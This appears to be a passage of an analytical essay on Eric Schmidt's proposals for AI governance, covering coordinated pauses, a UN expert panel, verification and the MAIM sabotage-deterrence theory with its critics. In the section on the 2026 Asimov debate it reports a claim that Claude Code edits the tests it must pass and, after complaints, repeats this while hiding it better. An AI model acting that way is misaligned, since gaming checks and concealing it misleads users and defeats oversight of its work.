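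Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published around the start of June 2026, sets out what a credible pause would need. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less, because this would mainly change which laboratory led. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, described this as a request that laboratories prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Such a slowdown is close to a policy version of Schmidt's remark, but his metaphor of a hand on a plug leaves out verification, which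 is the hard part.

### Has AI reached a trigger in 2026?

By the loose definition Schmidt used in April 2025, AI passed the line long ago. Anthropic reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with the 10% to 20% Schmidt had cited. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

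Its experiments give a better idea of how much of the research AI can do. In one, Anthropic tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared findings, closed 97% for about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

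AI models' judgement about what to try next remains weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. When the human's choice had been a good one, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic concludes that full recursive self-improvement is "not there yet".

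OpenAI's results are similarly mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. OpenAI said that humans were "still central".

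Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that this leads to an explosion. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, because progress gets harder as it goes. If, hypothetically, each advance sped up research by 10% but made the next advance 50% harder to find, progress would slow down unless the company kept adding researchers and chips. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the data are poor. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still expects superintelligence by 2030, though he concedes that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

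This dispute matters for Schmidt's proposal because he spoke on ABC of a system that "can self-improve" without saying how fast. If Naam is right, people who followed Schmidt's proposal might switch off a useful system that was never going to improve explosively. But if they waited for proof of an explosion, they might act too late. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that several AI pioneers worry about waiting too long.

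Laboratory leaders responded in September 2026 by calling for a slowdown, an earlier and gentler step than unplugging. Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Gardels reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the idea, at least in principle. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wanted a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A slowdown leaves existing systems running for the people who depend on them, but it needs the same trust between rivals.

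Schmidt had taken a different position that March, when he said AI was "not stoppable or controllable by any government or any single individual corporation". If he was right, someone could still unplug one dangerous machine, but it is hard to imagine how to "unplug them all" without an agreement between governments. He wanted to shape the technology and keep it from crossing certain lines, though the only one he named was harm to children. He also said, "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down."

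## What did he want done, and how did others respond?

Schmidt had opposed slowing AI down from the beginning. When Musk and others signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in the spring of 2023, he told an Australian newspaper that he was against it "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). But he said their concerns "could be understated", since large models were developing behaviour that nobody understood.

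He wanted the companies to write their own rules, because a government response "would be clumsy". "There's no one in the government who could get it right," Futurism quotes him as saying on NBC's *Meet the Press* that May. He hoped instead for "an agreement among the key players", as Hetzner quotes him, to avoid a race to the bottom. Such an agreement is fragile, because the first company to break it can take customers from those that keep it. Schmidt himself asked, in remarks that Walsh reported, how anyone would get chief executives "driven by revenue" to agree on anything.

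By November 2023 he had changed his position. "We want regulation," he said at the Axios summit, speaking for senior engineers in the industry. MeriTalk reported that he wanted global bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear plants, and the UN's climate panel, which summarises other people's research. Schmidt worked out only the second, milder idea in any detail.

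### A climate panel for AI

In October 2023, Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, called for a panel of computer scientists to inform politicians about AI. They argued in the Financial Times, in an article reprinted in Suleyman (2023), *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, that politicians couldn't regulate AI sensibly because they didn't know what it could do or how fast it was improving. The panel would regularly tell them which models existed, what those models could do and where they might be in three years.

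The panel would have had very little power. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), a fuller version that Schmidt and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed, would have given it no authority to regulate or make policy. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property to make them comfortable sharing information, but if a company refused, it would have to rely on public information. It could inform a government of a danger, but the government would still need some other means of stopping it. Schmidt accepted this, calling the efforts so far "not enough" but a beginning. He noted that a nuclear test-ban treaty had come some 18 years after Hiroshima, and said, "We don't have that kind of time."

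The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, thought even this went too far. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel called the panel a "historic mistake", arguing that the climate panel exaggerates risks and pressures scientists to conform. His colleague Jessica Melugin said that global regulation was unlikely to be the solution, whether or not AI posed an existential threat. Her objection mostly doesn't apply to Schmidt's panel, which couldn't have regulated anyone. Broughel has a better point, since an official consensus can discourage dissent. But without a panel, politicians would depend more on what the companies choose to tell them.

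A panel similar to the one Schmidt proposed now exists. The UN General Assembly approved an international scientific panel on AI in August 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The United Nations (2026) chose 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, with Yoshua Bengio as one of the two chairs, and they presented a preliminary report to governments in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's remit is broader than the one Schmidt wanted, which covered only safety and security. There is no good evidence that his proposal led to the UN panel, and many other people were asking for a similar body.

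### No surprises

Schmidt suggested a treaty between the US and China on "AI surprises" at the Aspen Security Forum in 2022, before he began warning about existential risk. According to AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach*, he feared that one side would see the other doing something unexplained, conclude "they're up to something", and start to arm. He compared this with missile tests, which states announce so that nobody mistakes them for an attack. But he asked "Who do we call?" and doubted that either government was ready to negotiate.

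He told Noema in 2024 that the rule would require each country to tell the other before training something completely new at the frontier of AI. This would make a war caused by misunderstanding less likely. But the rule wouldn't restrict what either country trained, so it would do nothing against a terrorist or a machine that didn't follow instructions.

Missile notices work partly because satellites detect the heat of a launch within seconds, so an unannounced launch is hard to hide. A data centre training a dangerous new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so a no-surprise rule for AI would need inspectors, or chips that report what they are doing, before either side could rely on it. The informal talks with China that Schmidt and Kissinger had helped to start were far from that point in 2024. They dealt mainly with biological and cyber threats, and neither side had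 an actionable proposal to consider.

### Who checks the models?

In Western countries, Schmidt wanted private companies to verify AI developers' public claims, because such companies could afford the right staff and equipment. He also expected AI to do much of the checking. A new model may have learned something that no human tester thinks to ask about and that won't show up unless someone asks, so testers have to question it "chunk by chunk".

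Private verification has gone badly before. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that failed. AI verifiers would face the same temptation if developers chose and paid them. A government could avoid this by assigning the verifiers and charging developers a levy to fund them. It is harder to know when to trust an AI checker, which may share the blind spots of the model it checks, especially if both learned from similar data.

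These measures don't help once a dangerous model is free to download. Schmidt told Noema that he was "much more concerned" about the spread of open-source AI than about China's access to advanced chips. According to Jaworek's summary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative of a conversation between Schmidt and the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, Schmidt worried that malicious people would use open models to make deadly pathogens. He expected an attack "from some corner that we are not expecting".

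Schmidt wanted models to have built-in guardrails that "evil people" couldn't undo. But anyone who has a model's parameters can usually train it, at little cost, to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the guardrails would have to withstand changes to the model itself. In 2023 he had called the spread of open-source AI "an unsolved problem" and invited Harvard students to solve it, the Harvard Gazette reported.

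### Deterrence by sabotage

Soon after *The Age of AI* came out, Schmidt told GZERO Media that physicists had worked with historians, economists and social scientists to invent nuclear deterrence, and that he wanted a similar effort for AI "before something bad happens". In March 2025 he offered his own theory of deterrence for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the training-data supplier Scale AI.

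The strategy has three parts. Competitiveness means securing a country's own supply of AI chips and drones, so that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, doesn't cripple the country. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Deterrence is the new part, and the three men called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

MAIM is based on rivals' fear that the only country with superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody could resist, or perhaps even a defence against nuclear missiles. Those rivals couldn't rely on promises that it would never use them, so they would try to wreck its superintelligence project before it succeeded, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles. They could probably do it, because data centres are large, hot and hard to hide. If every government understands this, none has much to gain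 from racing for dominance.

Schmidt and his co-authors used this reasoning against a congressional commission's proposal, popular in Washington, for a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. As Nolan reported, they replied that such a plan assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", when rivals would be more likely to attack the project.

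The most damaging objection comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of the early work on nuclear deterrence. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. In a nuclear standoff, the attacker loses cities that it could have kept by staying peaceful. Under MAIM, a country may as well race, because if it gets caught it loses only the programme it would have lost by stopping, and if it doesn't get caught it wins the race.

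Hendrycks and Khoja replied to this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which Schmidt did not co-author. They said MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to race, because that country must spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which reveals its intentions. They also said that sabotage should target especially risky methods, above all fully autonomous AI research, so that a country could keep its AI programme by choosing a slower route. This is a fair answer to the claim that stopping is as bad for a country as being sabotaged. But it also weakens the theory, because the threat of sabotage would then make a race slower and more expensive rather than prevent it.

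Another difficulty is knowing when to strike. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that AI might go from automating research to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that in most projections this takes months to years. They added that a threat can work without an exact threshold, and gave the example of the US power grid, which nobody has taken down with a cyberattack even though nobody knows exactly how America would respond. But the automation of AI research is gradual, so it would be harder to notice than a blackout.

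Critics also feared that a government with bad intelligence would attack too early and start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja said this danger comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. That is largely true, but some of their own advice creates problems. They want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but weak defences can also let in thieves, which undercuts nonproliferation. The no-surprise rule is also hard to reconcile with MAIM, because a country that announces its next big training run tells its rivals when to sabotage it.

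Oscar Delaney had criticised the theory with Peter Wildeford in Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. In a later review, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tried to put numbers on it:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone had superintelligence
- if so, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months
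- if that happened, a 60% chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these three probabilities gives about 25%. Delaney presents that as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by the definitions above, such a delay doesn't require the US to back down, so its probability is 42%. The chance that the delay happens and the US also backs down is 25%. All three probabilities are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can find each step plausible and still expect the whole theory to fail.

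Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as Cold War planners protected missiles so that nobody would feel pressed to fire first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint over threats of preventive war.

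### What did people tell him to his face?

When they debated in April 2024, Bengio objected mainly to Schmidt's trust in companies. Schmidt had said that industry leaders were asking for regulation. Bengio answered that the people in these companies don't want a catastrophe, but the companies "are in this race to win", according to TIME. He also said there were too few laws to make companies protect their AI systems from theft. Schmidt thought Western countries would pass such laws and was more worried about "institutions we don't have control over". But those institutions would gain the same capabilities if they got a stolen copy of an American model, so the foreign threat depends partly on American security. The two men agreed that the moment when AI begins to operate without human control will be very dangerous.

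Schmidt met more opposition two years later in New York, at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), held on 17 March, judging by the panellists' St Patrick's Day greetings. He told the panel that companies knew the dangers and that AI would eventually control AI, and the host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked what could go wrong.

The answer was that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, sometimes edits the tests it is supposed to pass. When the user complains, it apologises, then does it again and hides it better. The transcript attributes this answer to Schmidt, but the speaker was almost certainly Nate Soares, because Schmidt soon replied to "your problem of it deceiving you". Schmidt's solution was to tell the system to do all the steps. He claimed it would then obey. "Sometimes," said Soares. "It will, trust me," Schmidt replied. His assurance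 was strange, given that he had warned in 2023 that a powerful system might not tell people the truth.

Soares compared AI companies to engineers building a nuclear plant with one team trying to find out what is happening inside it and another measuring whether it is exploding. He wanted a treaty that banned building AI smarter than people but didn't restrict self-driving cars or drug discovery. Schmidt claimed there was "plenty of evidence" that superintelligence can be contained, but didn't say what it was. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so any evidence must come from weaker systems, and Soares argues that methods that work on those may fail on a smarter one.

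Kate Crawford, who studies the social and environmental costs of AI at the University of Southern California, objected instead that a company driven by shareholder value will build its systems to make a profit, whatever values it advertises. Schmidt replied that "shareholder value is destroyed when all humans are dead". This is true, but it doesn't make profit a good safeguard. Suppose a company can earn a fortune by taking a 1% chance of killing everyone. If things went wrong, its shareholders would lose their money and their lives, but nearly all of the eight billion victims would be other people who had no say. A rival might also take the same chance, so holding back could look pointless.

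When Schmidt said that US law already governs the companies, Crawford replied that no administration had ever shown less interest in regulating AI. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, asked why AI companies couldn't give warranties, as makers of other products do. Schmidt said that some abilities emerge unexpectedly in new models and nobody knows how to test for them beforehand. He said the only way to prevent this would be to ban larger models, so people had to be "tolerant" of mistakes that companies would then fix. He may be right about the testing, but fixing mistakes afterwards can't prevent the many deaths he had warned of in London.

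### Is he inconsistent?

In November 2026, after an election that had exposed public hostility to AI, Schmidt complained to Axios that "our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits." He said people heard "all the negatives", though he had made some of the most quotable negative statements himself. TechRadar's *Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits* objected that millions of people had used chatbots and could judge the benefits for themselves.

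He has a lot of money at stake. Anthropic listed him among the investors in its first large funding round, in 2021, and he helped fund Suleyman's Inflection AI in 2023. When he proposed the expert panel that October, two of his co-signatories ran companies he had invested in, a fact missing from the proposal's note on its authors. He also founded Swift Beat, a drone company that agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine. Through his philanthropy, he has also paid for research on AI's dangers. In 2022 he and his wife, Wendy, committed $125 million over five years to AI2050, a programme on making AI beneficial, and in 2025 their organisation Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for AI safety research. Bengio is among the scientists Schmidt Sciences has funded.

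Schmidt usually defends AI by saying that its benefits are enormous. In 2023 he challenged his audience to argue that giving everyone in the world an AI doctor and an AI tutor would be "net negative", and at the museum he cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He called AI "underhyped" in a 2025 TED talk, and this view is consistent with both his enthusiasm and his warnings, since somebody who thinks a technology is more powerful than most people realise has reason both to want it and to fear it.

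His positions on open models and on the race with China are harder to reconcile. He had warned that open models go straight to America's enemies, but in January 2025 he urged the US to invest in open-source AI to compete with China's DeepSeek. He could argue that Chinese models will spread anyway, so an American one would add influence without adding much danger, but terrorists could download the American model too. And three months after telling ABC that it was crucial for America to win the race, he signed a paper warning that a bid for dominance invites sabotage. Under the paper's strategy, a country can be competitive as long as it doesn't seek a monopoly, but Chinese military leaders might not see the difference if America pulled ahead.

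Schmidt's investments in American AI and drones are a better reason to check his advice than to doubt his warnings. AI systems did learn to find zero-day exploits, as he had predicted, and they would have done so whatever shares he owned. But some of his advice suits an investor like him: that companies should write their own rules, that private firms should do the verifying, and that nobody should pause, because China wouldn't.

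The last of these arguments was weaker in 2023 than he made it sound. A year later he told Noema that China was about two years behind the US. With that lead, a six-month pause would probably have left America well ahead even if China had ignored it. By 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought the gap was only months, which makes his argument considerably stronger now than when he first used it.
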